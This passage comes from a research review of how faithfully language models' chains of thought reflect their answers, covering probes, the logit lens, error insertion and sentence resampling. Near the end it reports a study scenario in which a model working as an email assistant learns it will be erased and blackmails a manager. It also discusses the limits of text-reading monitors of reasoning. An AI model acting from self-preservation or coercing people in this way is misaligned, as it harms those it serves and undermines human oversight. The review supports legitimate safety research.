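| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

Size alone can't explain the differences, since two of the models have 14 billion parameters but very different rates. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B never produced a second marker when it closed its own reasoning block on MATH problems. When DEER stopped the model early on the same problems and removed at least 90% of the reasoning, the rate rose to about 40%.

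The text before the second marker looks like ordinary reasoning. It often contains "Wait", and it tends to be longer when the early stop removed more text (a correlation of 0.67). It also seems to improve accuracy. Koh and colleagues increased DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's attention to the inserted marker, which made the model more likely to stop. Accuracy fell from 92% to 80% on the 99 MATH chains where it had previously kept reasoning.

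A short prefix can look sufficient when it isn't, because the model may continue reasoning before it answers. If a model reads three sentences, generates another 500 tokens of hidden reasoning and then answers correctly, a researcher who checks only the answer will conclude that three sentences were enough. The estimated horizon will be too early, and the error will be largest for the shortest prefixes, where the model has the most reasoning left to do.

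Scalena and colleagues largely avoid this by opening a box for the answer, reading the confidence at the next token and allowing at most 64 tokens in total, which leaves little room to resume a long calculation. When Koh and colleagues placed a template for a boxed answer straight after the marker, the rate in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B with DEER fell from 16.3% to between 1.6% and 5.6%, depending on the template.

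But asking for a boxed answer may lead a model to give an answer it would not otherwise have given. Zhou and colleagues cut 160 chains of thought short and closed the reasoning block, with and without a request for a boxed answer. Without the request, 69% of the chains produced no answer. For the rest, the answers with and without the request were both right or both wrong in 86% of cases.

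## Reading the answer inside the model before it is written

Forcing a model to answer early interrupts it and can change what it does. Researchers can avoid this by reading the model's internal activations while it writes its chain of thought. If they can identify the answer long before the text states it, the steps in between may add little. Boppana and colleagues and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* both report that the answer can often be read this early. But Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that on some tasks it can't be read until the calculation is almost finished.

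### Comparing the text with the activations

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of MMLU exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the graduate-level GPQA. Every question has four options. At each step of a chain, they predicted the model's eventual choice in three ways:

- **Attention probe.** This small classifier reads the activations for all the text so far. It learns which tokens to give the most weight, takes a weighted average of their activations, and turns the result into a probability for each option.
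- **Forced answer.** The model itself picks an option after the cut.
- **Monitor.** A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and names the option the first model seems to favour. Its instructions are not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text doesn't yet point to an option.

On MMLU, the attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the chain. A simpler probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time, so the answer seems readable at certain tokens but not at most. An attention probe trained on randomly shuffled answers scored 28%, about chance.

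The probe and the forced answers were accurate on MMLU from the start of the chain, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative". On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

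They summarise the difference with a "performativity rate", which compares how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the chain. If the probe's accuracy goes from 80% to 100% and the monitor's from 20% to 100%, the gains are 0.2 and 0.8, and the rate is the difference between them, about 0.6.

| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
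| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for gpt-oss. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU, and the probes were less accurate when transferred to GPQA-Diamond. This does not fully explain the low GPQA-Diamond figures, because the forced answers need no probe and give similar rates.

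The rate has two weaknesses. It depends on how quickly the monitor catches up with the probe, not on how far behind it is. If the monitor stayed 40 points behind the probe throughout, the rate would be zero even though the text concealed the answer. The monitor's instructions also make it cautious. A person reading a chain about an easy question could often guess the model's choice by answering the question, but the monitor isn't allowed to do this. So the gap shows how late the text reveals a preference, but a reader might predict the answer much earlier.

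An early reading can also differ from the chain's final answer. In another MMLU example, about a line of Python code, the probe assigned 90% confidence to an option that was right for Python 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. The probe's confidence was at least 90% from beginning to end in only 215 of 522 MMLU chains (41%), even though these questions were fairly easy.

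### Model size and changes of mind

Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, the probe could read the answer early in the full DeepSeek-R1's chain. In the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the probe's accuracy stayed flat and then rose late in the chain. In the smallest model, it began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models often rely less on their chains.

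The trend is uncertain. The three middle models gave similar results, though their sizes range more than fourfold, and DeepSeek-R1 differs from all of them in architecture and training as well as size. The probes also worked less well on the smaller models, so a late rise may partly reflect a poor probe. In the 14-billion-parameter model, probes on most layers could not read the answer at all, which Boppana and colleagues suspect was a training problem.

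They then asked whether phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me reconsider" are also performative. Their monitor labelled each step where the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered its reasoning. The 215 MMLU chains with consistently high confidence had 2.0 such steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the other chains. Backtracking was rare in both groups, at 0.1 and 0.3 per 100 steps. For gpt-oss, the totals for all three kinds of step were 5.3 and 9.6 per 100.

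Changes of direction are about twice as common when the probe is less sure, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. This result does not support the abstract's statement that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, because a model that is confident throughout still writes nearly half as many of them per step.

The timing of reconsiderations is even less clear. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as in other windows. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the window length and the threshold for a large shift. A "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model's preferred answer is changing at that moment.

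### Stopping when the probe is confident

If the probe can read the answer early, a program can stop the chain there and report the probe's prediction. According to the abstract, this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In the detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, however, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond, with 97% of the original performance kept in both cases. Boppana and colleagues also give 68% as the maximum saving in a post on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of them work.

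Savings this large show that much of the text was unnecessary for most MMLU questions. The 3% loss means that some chains would have reached a better answer if they had continued. The method also needs a fixed list of options, so it would not work directly on the egg problem, whose answer could be any number.

### The logit lens

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a final matrix converts the last layer's activations into logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough estimate of the token the model would write if it stopped processing there.

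After each step, the study uses the logit lens to find the probability of the correct answer. If this is above 0.3, it counts the model as committed. Separately, it checks whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far. The agreement score is the share of steps where these two yes-or-no results match. Here is how it would work on the egg problem, with invented probabilities:

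| Step | Probability of 18 | Committed? | Has 18 appeared? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 | 0.10 | No | No | Yes |
| Each egg sells for $2. | 0.75 | Yes | No | No |
| 9 × 2 = 18 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| So she makes $18. | 0.97 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four steps match, so the agreement score is 75%. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the average score was 61.9%. Scores depended more on the problem set than on the model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 91% on PrOntoQA but 28% on ProsQA, where the model must find a path through a network of made-up categories.

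Because the score counts mismatches in both directions, a low score can mean either that the model had the answer before writing it or that the text contained the answer while the logit lens gave it a low probability. The second mismatch can easily occur because the logit lens shows what the model is likely to write next. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B derived that an expression is at least 16, but the logit lens gave 16 a probability of 0.00 after that step. The probability was 1.00 after the next step, which stated that the minimum is 16. A limitation noted in the study is that the method may be detecting commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

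Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to interpret its activations, found the answer in about a quarter of steps where the logit lens did not, and the reverse almost never happened. This also suggests that the logit lens misses answers more often than it falsely detects them, so the study treats 61.9% as a lower limit on the true agreement.

#### Five kinds of mismatch

The study sorts the mismatches into five overlapping categories. The shares are of about 168,000 detections.

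| Category | What happens | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | Text and logit lens disagree, and the answer's probability barely changes | 58.0 |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability changes a lot, but the text gives no sign of it | 19.9 |
| Contradictory state | Text and logit lens disagree while the lens shows high confidence | 15.5 |
| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends without any correction in the text | 5.2 |
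| Premature convergence | The lens finds the answer at least two steps before the text states it | 1.4 |

Many of the steps labeled "confabulated" are correct calculations. The study's interpretation is that the model has already settled on its answer and keeps writing text that looks like reasoning.

Under this definition, a step can count as confabulated even when the logit lens shows no commitment to the answer. The answer's probability must be steady, but it doesn't have to be high. If the text has stated the answer and the lens keeps giving it a probability of 0.01, every further step counts as confabulated. This may be common, since about 85% of confabulated steps come from chains where the lens did *not* find the answer two or more steps before the text stated it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the figure is 99%, and the text tends to state the answer before the lens finds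 it.

In a subset of 314 chains, the average probability at these steps was 0.85, so the study's interpretation fits most of them. But that subset contains only 1,704 of the nearly 100,000 confabulated steps. The 58.0% is better understood as the share of mismatches where the reading was stable than as the share where the model's answer was already fixed.

#### Swapping and cutting the settled steps

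The swap test described earlier replaced these steps with text from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.002, compared with 0.020 for a nearby step. The difference is statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.039).

The near-zero average combines large effects in opposite directions. On a task of tracking shuffled objects, the swap raised accuracy by 9.7 points, which partly offset the loss already noted on PrOntoQA. If these steps had no effect on the models' answers, accuracy should not have changed on either task. The test is good evidence that confabulated steps matter less on average than neighbouring steps, but not that they never matter.

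In a second test, the study cut the chain at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. However, the study chose the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability, and a random cut will often come before the model has reached the answer. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was only 2.8 points. It ranged from about 4 to 10 points on logic, tracking, planning and exam questions, and was close to zero on MATH and GPQA-Diamond.

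#### Qwen models and their distilled counterparts

Three pairs of models give some evidence about the effects of training. Each pair has a Qwen2.5 model trained to follow instructions and a model of the same size and architecture distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Parameters | Agreement, Qwen2.5 (%) | Agreement, R1-distilled (%) | Mismatches, Qwen2.5 | Mismatches, R1-distilled |
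|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 72.4 | 71.9 | 17,338 | 17,971 |
| 14 billion | 50.1 | 55.7 | 36,025 | 21,881 |
| 32 billion | 66.3 | 55.7 | 17,538 | 25,858 |

Agreement hardly changes in the 7-billion-parameter pair, rises in the 14-billion pair and falls in the 32-billion pair. Most of that fall comes from MMLU-Pro, where agreement drops from 90% to 23%. Without that benchmark, the average fall is about 1 point. If training on reasoning text made models settle on answers early and then pad their chains, agreement should fall in every pair.

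The nine models' MMLU-Pro scores look suspicious because they fall into two separate groups, one between 90% and 92% and the other between 13% and 25%. Within Qwen2.5, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models score 90%, while the 14-billion-parameter model scores 19%. The split could come from how the models write the answer, for example if some name the option's letter early in the chain and others only at the end. A gradual difference in how they reason would be unlikely to produce it.

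The mix of mismatches also changes at 32 billion parameters. Confabulated steps fall from 57.6% to 37.4% of the total, and contradictory states rise from 7.1% to 28.9%. The number of confabulated steps falls only slightly, from 10,096 to 9,674. Their share falls mainly because contradictory states increase sixfold, from 1,246 to 7,480, although the study describes the change as a shift from one kind of failure to another.

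The pairs therefore provide only limited evidence about training. They rule out architecture and size as explanations for the differences within each pair. But neither model is an earlier version of the other, and distillation changes the style and length of the chain and may also change the reasoning. The distilled models were trained on text generated by a model that had undergone reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning itself. Measuring one model before and after each stage of training is a more direct test.

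### Answers that appear only at the end of a calculation

Xu and colleagues trained a probe they call Tele-Lens to read the final answer from the activations at a single token. They applied it at every position in the chain, on 12 tasks. They used two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the right format.

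The clearest result comes from a task called Parity. The model reads a string of digits and must say whether a particular digit, such as 7, appears an even or odd number of times. It usually goes through the string and keeps a running count. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to the final answer just after the model had dealt with each of the last few digits. Guessing would give 0.50.

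| Model | Third-to-last digit | Second-to-last digit | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

With one digit left, the model's text contains an almost complete count, and the last digit is in the question. The model would only need to check that digit and add one if it matches, but the probe detects no sign that it has done so. On Cycle, a task about whether two points in a network are connected, the answer also became readable only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

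A probe can miss an answer that is present in the model. Tele-Lens reads one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that a one-token probe did barely better than chance on chains where an attention probe succeeded. Tele-Lens is unlikely to have missed an early answer on Parity, though. It does find early signs of the answer on other tasks. And if Qwen3-32B had the answer at the start, it should be able to give it without a chain, but it gets 47% of Parity problems right that way, which is no better than guessing.

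Xu and colleagues also tried to predict other features of the chain. The probe for the task-trained model could usually place the next token or two among its top five guesses, but its accuracy fell for tokens further ahead, especially on factual questions. It could not reliably predict the length of the chain from the first few tokens, except on tasks where the length follows from the length of the question. They conclude that models have a "myopic horizon", meaning that models mostly work out the next small step without a detailed plan for the rest.

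Here, "horizon" means how far ahead a model has computed, which differs from how Ye and colleagues use the term. A model can have both a short planning horizon and a reasoning horizon. In one Parity example, Qwen3-32B counts nine 7s, concludes that the answer is odd, and then lists all the digits again to check. It needed the count but perhaps not the check.

### Why the type of task matters

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the results are arranged by how well a model does without a chain. These are Xu and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-32B:

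| Task | Correct without chain (%) | Correct with chain (%) | When the probe can read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 47 | 81 | After the last digit |
| Cycle | 45 | 97 | After a complete path or loop |
| MMLU | 79 | 91 | Partly, from early in the chain |
| CommonsenseQA | 78 | 82 | Partly, from early in the chain |

A probe can often find the answer early if the model can recall it, but if the model has to compute it through a series of dependent steps, the answer isn't there until those steps are done. Boppana and colleagues' contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond fits this pattern. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same pattern in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, where they trained probes on five models of up to 9 billion parameters to read the answer before the chain begins. The probes' AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random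 "no" case, was at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction, where the chain improved accuracy most.

Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal on easy questions as a vague impression. On almost every task, a prediction taken from the start of the chain was less accurate than asking the model to answer without reasoning. They could skip the chain with almost no loss of accuracy only when the early signal was very clear, which was the case for 16% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12% of MMLU questions and no Parity problems. Those figures are far below the 68% of tokens that Boppana and colleagues saved on MMLU, partly because Xu and colleagues decided after five tokens, whereas an attention probe can stop the chain at any point.

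The format of the answer may explain some of the remaining differences. Xu and colleagues turned their mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and found that the answer usually became readable near the end of the chain. Scalena and colleagues, who mostly used open answers on mathematics, found a much earlier commitment boundary in some models. On the egg problem, a model might work out 18 halfway through its chain and match it to an option only at the end, so a probe for the number would succeed long before a probe for the letter.

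ProsQA fits this pattern less well. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that models get almost none of its problems right without a chain and over 94% right with one, yet the logit lens often finds the answer very early. The paper interprets this as a case where the chain is useful but a poor record of when the answer formed. It also reports that agreement tends to be lower where chains help more (r = −0.42), but the correlation is near zero without ProsQA (r = 0.09). ProsQA questions normally offer two candidates, so guessing should get about half of them right. The near-zero score without a chain therefore suggests that the models gave direct answers in a form the scoring didn't accept. If so, they may have needed the chain less than the scores imply.

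### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer. The model might use that information to produce its answer, use it for something else or not use it at all.

One possible use of an answer held in a model's activations is writing the next few words. A model that is about to write "Could it be option B?" must have something in its activations that leads to the "B", whether or not it will choose B. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on invented logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate, in chains that went on to the right answer. One probe identified the candidate it was about to name 97% of the time. Another probe, trained to identify the final answer from the same activations,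 was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. Accuracy at identifying the final answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it to 86% one token before.

This is a serious concern for the logit lens, which is designed to show what a model is likely to write. It is less of a problem for attention probes on MMLU. Han and colleagues trained such a probe on Qwen3-8B, and it predicted the final answer much better than the next option to be mentioned, even before the chain had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was detecting something about what this model would choose and not just solving the questions. Han and colleagues can't say whether the difference from their puzzle results comes from the model, the task or the type of probe.

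Changing a model's activations is a better way to test whether it uses the information in them than reading them is. In the logic puzzles, Han and colleagues took the activations from just before the model named one candidate and replaced them with those from just before it named another. The next candidate the model wrote switched to match the replacement in 70% of 397 cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. Han and colleagues regard this result as exploratory.

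Cox and colleagues found a larger effect on answers. They identified a direction in the model's activations before the chain began that separated eventual "yes" answers from "no" answers, then pushed the activations along it. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equal push in an unrelated direction. But they applied the push at every token of the chain, so it could change the reasoning as well. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then drew the wrong conclusion from that. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer while the model writes, but not that the model relied on its early answer without the push. In a reasoning model, the same push rarely changed the answer.

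Probes and corruption tests can give very different results, as they did on Cox and colleagues' questions about anachronisms. Probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the chain began. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers, so the models seldom needed it. Yet when Cox and colleagues gave them a chain with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The steps can therefore still overturn the answer on this task, even though the probe results would put the reasoning horizon before the first step.

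## Letting the model continue from a changed step

A false step can do much less damage when the model can keep writing than when it must answer at once, because it has a chance to repair the error. When Ye and colleagues made Gemma 2 9B answer at once, a false step reduced its answer margin on GSM8K by 61.5%, and it got 30% of the problems wrong. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the same model kept writing, and the error reached the answer in only 3.9% of GSM8K cases.

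### When an error reaches the answer

The study starts with problems that the model solves correctly in at least three steps. It makes one step false, removes the steps after it and lets the model continue. On GSM8K, the false step has a wrong number or operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult logic and language tasks, the errors are in words, such as a confidently stated wrong answer or a reversed conclusion. The study counts an error as carried through if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, it classes the error as either ignored or corrected, using a language model to judge unclear cases.

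| Problems | Error carried to the answer (%) | Error ignored (%) | Error corrected (%) | Accuracy before any change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 22.3 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 74.8 |
| BBH | 40.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 57.9 |

Errors reach the answer more often on tasks that Gemma finds harder. According to the study, this is because Gemma can solve easy problems without the written step but depends on it near the limit of its ability. The best evidence comes from MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of error are the same for every subject. The share of MMLU errors that reached the answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, although the second figure comes from only 54 continuations.

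The GSM8K figure is low partly because of the errors chosen. Nearly four fifths of them changed an operator, and only 2.6% of those led to a wrong answer, compared with 8.6% for changed numbers. Changing "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" to "16 + 3 − 4 = 9" makes the line false, but the next step can still use the correct result if the edit leaves the 9 unchanged.

The study also put errors in words into GSM8K chains and numerical errors into BBH's multistep arithmetic problems, to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the error type. The table shows how often each error reached the answer.

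| Kind of error | GSM8K (%) | BBH multistep arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| In words | 6.5 | 18.6 |

In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. The table seems inconsistent with such a small share for the kind of error. On multistep arithmetic, changing the kind of error moves the rate by 46 points. When the errors are in words, these problems also have a lower rate than MMLU, even though the regression ranks them as the hardest. On BBH's object-counting and true-or-false logic problems, numerical errors reached the answer only 16–19% of the time. Difficulty clearly matters, but it also seems to matter whether the error changes a quantity that the rest of the calculation uses.

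### Earlier errors do more damage

The results by position bear most directly on a reasoning horizon. They combine all three sets of problems.

| Position of the error | Ignored (%) | Corrected (%) | Carried to the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 37.2 | 29.3 | 33.5 |
| 50% | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| 75% | 53.9 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

Errors matter less the later they come, but the decline is gradual. A false step three quarters of the way through still led to a wrong answer more than a fifth of the time. Ye and colleagues reported the opposite pattern, with the largest effect at 70–85% of the chain. The studies' designs may explain the difference. If the model is forced to answer, a late error may put a wrong result right before the answer, whereas if the model continues, an early error has more later steps to spread through.

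Errors reached the answer more often when more steps were left, 19.7% of the time with one or two and 41.0% with nine or more. The steady decline from early to late errors disappears among chains with three or four steps left, where the rates were 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. But this comparison mixes chains of very different lengths. With three or four steps left, an error at the 25% mark must be in a chain of about four or five steps, and an error at the 75% mark in a chain of 12 to 16. The study attributes the high late figure to short chains from hard tasks, but the late errors in this group are in the long chains.

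The last position tested is also too early to rule out a horizon. If the effect of a false step dropped to nothing 85% of the way through the chain, a test that stops at 75% would miss it.

### Did the model ignore the error or correct it?

The study shows that its distinction between ignoring and correcting an error is unreliable. The judge classed anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% of recoveries as ignoring the error, depending on which of four differently worded sets of instructions it received. Many disputed cases resemble one from a logic problem, in which the false step states that "not(True)" is True. Gemma then calculates with the right value without comment. It may have rejected the false statement or never used it, and the text doesn't show which.

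Two people then labelled 500 continuations without seeing the judge's labels. They always agreed about whether the error had reached the answer. But of 119 continuations that the study had counted as corrections, they classed 86 as ignoring the error. Gemma therefore probably corrects errors openly much less often than the first table suggests.

They also found that 14 of the 35 BBH answers the study had marked wrong were right, usually because the scoring program had picked up a stray letter "A" from the text. In a small random sample, the labellers found that the error had reached the answer in 6 of 25 BBH cases, while the study had counted 11. The true BBH rate is therefore probably well below the 40.9% in the main result. The order of the three sets stayed the same, with 4 of 27 for MMLU and 0 of 8 for GSM8K, but these samples are too small to confirm that BBH and MMLU differ.

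### Recovery in reasoning models

The study repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often errors reached the answer.

| Problems | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | R1-distilled 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| BBH | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

Llama follows the same pattern as Gemma at higher rates, which fits its lower accuracy. The distilled model carries far fewer errors through on MMLU and BBH. The study's explanation is that reinforcement learning taught the model to check its work. A simpler explanation is that the model could have taken the answer from its thinking block, if that was still in the input. The study changed only the numbered steps that the model writes after this block, when it has already worked through the problem. The model also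 solved only 38.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with about 85% in public tests, so the chains may not be typical of it.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on problems that all nine had already solved. They altered each chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, then sampled eight continuations. Some alterations added a false step or an invented mathematical fact, while others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia.

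In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations were correct on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and earlier changes did more harm, as with Gemma. Because the test includes only problems that every model can solve, it probably overstates how well the models recover in general. Some of the supposedly false steps may also have been true. One problem concerns a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. In the printed example, the supposedly wrong step is that 500 plus the number equals 12 less than nine times the number, which is correct.

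Recovering from noise and false steps also made some chains more than 200% longer, so a changed step can affect how much a model writes without affecting its answer. When paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" from the chain, the models wrote less and made more mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that these expressions help models to recover.

#### A wrong conclusion followed by the right answer

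A model can also finish its thinking with the wrong result and still give the right answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show this with the egg problem in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They began the thinking of a 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model with a step containing "3 + 4 = 6". The model continued from that step and concluded that Janet makes $20, but after closing its thinking block it answered $18.

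Phan and colleagues found this on 55–78% of GSM8K problems with an inserted error, depending on which of three R1-distilled models they tested. Fewer than 6% of the chains openly corrected the error. The rate varies a lot between models, and Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on MATH-500. Without an inserted error, at most 1.9% of chains reached a wrong conclusion and then gave a right answer.

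They call the behaviour hidden self-correction and argue that the model detects the error internally. The model might instead solve the problem again in its reply. They tested this by hiding the question, and the pattern persisted. But the model could still take the 16, 3 and 4 from its thinking and redo the sum, so the test shows only that it doesn't need to reread the question.

The false step changed the result at the end of the thinking but not the reply, so whether an experimenter finds an effect depends on which one they measure.

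### Resampling a sentence

An inserted error is usually something the model would not have written, and it can have odd effects. When *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted statements giving a wrong answer into Llama's GSM8K chains, Llama wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases. It seems to have treated the inserted statement as its final answer.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by having the model write the replacement. To test a sentence, they remove it and everything after it, then let the model continue from that point to a final answer 100 times. They also generate 100 continuations with the sentence in place. If the two sets of answers differ, the sentence affects the answer.

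The model will often write much the same sentence again, which reveals little about what happens without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the replacements that differ enough in meaning, as measured by a separate model that compares sentences. Their score is:

importance = D_KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are identical. Suppose the model answers 18 in 90% of continuations and 20 in the rest with the original sentence, but gives each answer half the time with a different sentence. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

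#### Plans and calculations

They applied this to 20 chains, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled model. The chains came from ten MATH problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan had the largest effects, along with those that express uncertainty or go back over earlier work. Calculations had smaller effects. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model.

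Forced answers gave a different ranking, with calculations first. One problem shows why. The task is to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first calculates that five base-16 digits, at four binary digits each, give 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. In sentence 13, the model writes that it will convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which leads to the right answer, 19.

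Resampling shows a large jump in accuracy at sentence 13. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't show the jump, because the model has chosen a better method but hasn't yet carried it out. Researchers using truncation tests can therefore attribute an answer to the calculation that produces it and overlook the earlier decision to do that calculation.

Resampling has the opposite weakness. If the chain for the egg problem includes the plan "Find how many eggs she sells, then multiply by 2", almost every continuation will contain "9 × 2 = 18". That calculation will get a low importance score because the model would have written it anyway, even though making it false could still change the answer. Resampling may also produce very few replacements with a different meaning, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

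Resampling measures how much a sentence changes the reasoning that follows, while a corruption test measures how much damage an error in that sentence would do. The two methods may therefore give different horizons.

#### Where the important sentences fall

Sentences that set up the problem come about 10% of the way through on average and have fairly high importance. Checks tend to be in the second half and have lower importance. Statements of the final answer come about 90% of the way through and have the lowest importance. This is almost the reverse of Garcia's results on finished chains, where the answer line often mattered most. Once the model has worked out the answer, it will state the same one however often the experimenter resamples that line.

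The importance scores can't show how much of a chain comes after a horizon, because Bogdan and colleagues focus on the sentences before the answer has settled, stopping at the point after which more than 98% of continuations give the same answer. That point is a kind of horizon, stricter than the commitment boundary because the model has to keep reaching the same answer after further reasoning. This point probably comes later on problems that the model solves only 25–75% of the time than on easier ones.

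#### Steps that come back

Removing a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can write the same thing a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore keep resampling until the content stays out of the chain. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes. The content of an early sentence has more of the chain left in which to reappear, so removing each sentence only once could make early steps look less important than they are.

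They tested the method on an invented scenario in which a model works as an email assistant, learns that a manager plans to erase it, and finds out that he is having an affair. In some runs, the model blackmails him. Resampling each sentence once suggested that all kinds of sentence had about the same effect. When a sentence's content was removed and did not return, sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect than the others. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect, and the model usually stopped making them after one to four attempts to remove them.

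Macar and colleagues also compared sentences they inserted with sentences the model produced itself, using ones that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other chains hardly changed how often the model blackmailed the manager. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail completely.

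But the advantage of natural text may not extend to mathematics. The table shows how often an added sentence did not visibly change the text after it.

| Added sentence | Blackmail scenario (%) | MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5 | 9.2 |
| Produced by the model | 11.4 | 32.3 |

On MATH, the model ignored its own sentences more often than it ignored the researchers' sentences. This is some reassurance about tests that insert text into mathematical chains, but the sentences tested expressed things like doubt, and an incorrect sum might have a different effect.

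### Requiring a predicted answer

A wrong answer after an edit doesn't prove that the model used the edited step, because the edit may have confused it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* counts any wrong answer as an error carried through. As a check, it measured the share of words unique to the false step that reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, the share was 38% when the answer was wrong and 27% when the model ignored the error. On MMLU and BBH, it was below 4% in both cases, so the evidence that the wrong answers there came from the inserted claims is weak.

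Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, use a stricter criterion. They work out beforehand which answer the changed step implies, and count an effect only if the model gives that answer. In the egg problem, changing the 9 to an 8 should give an answer of 16. An answer of 20 would show that the edit had disrupted the reasoning, but wouldn't count as an effect.

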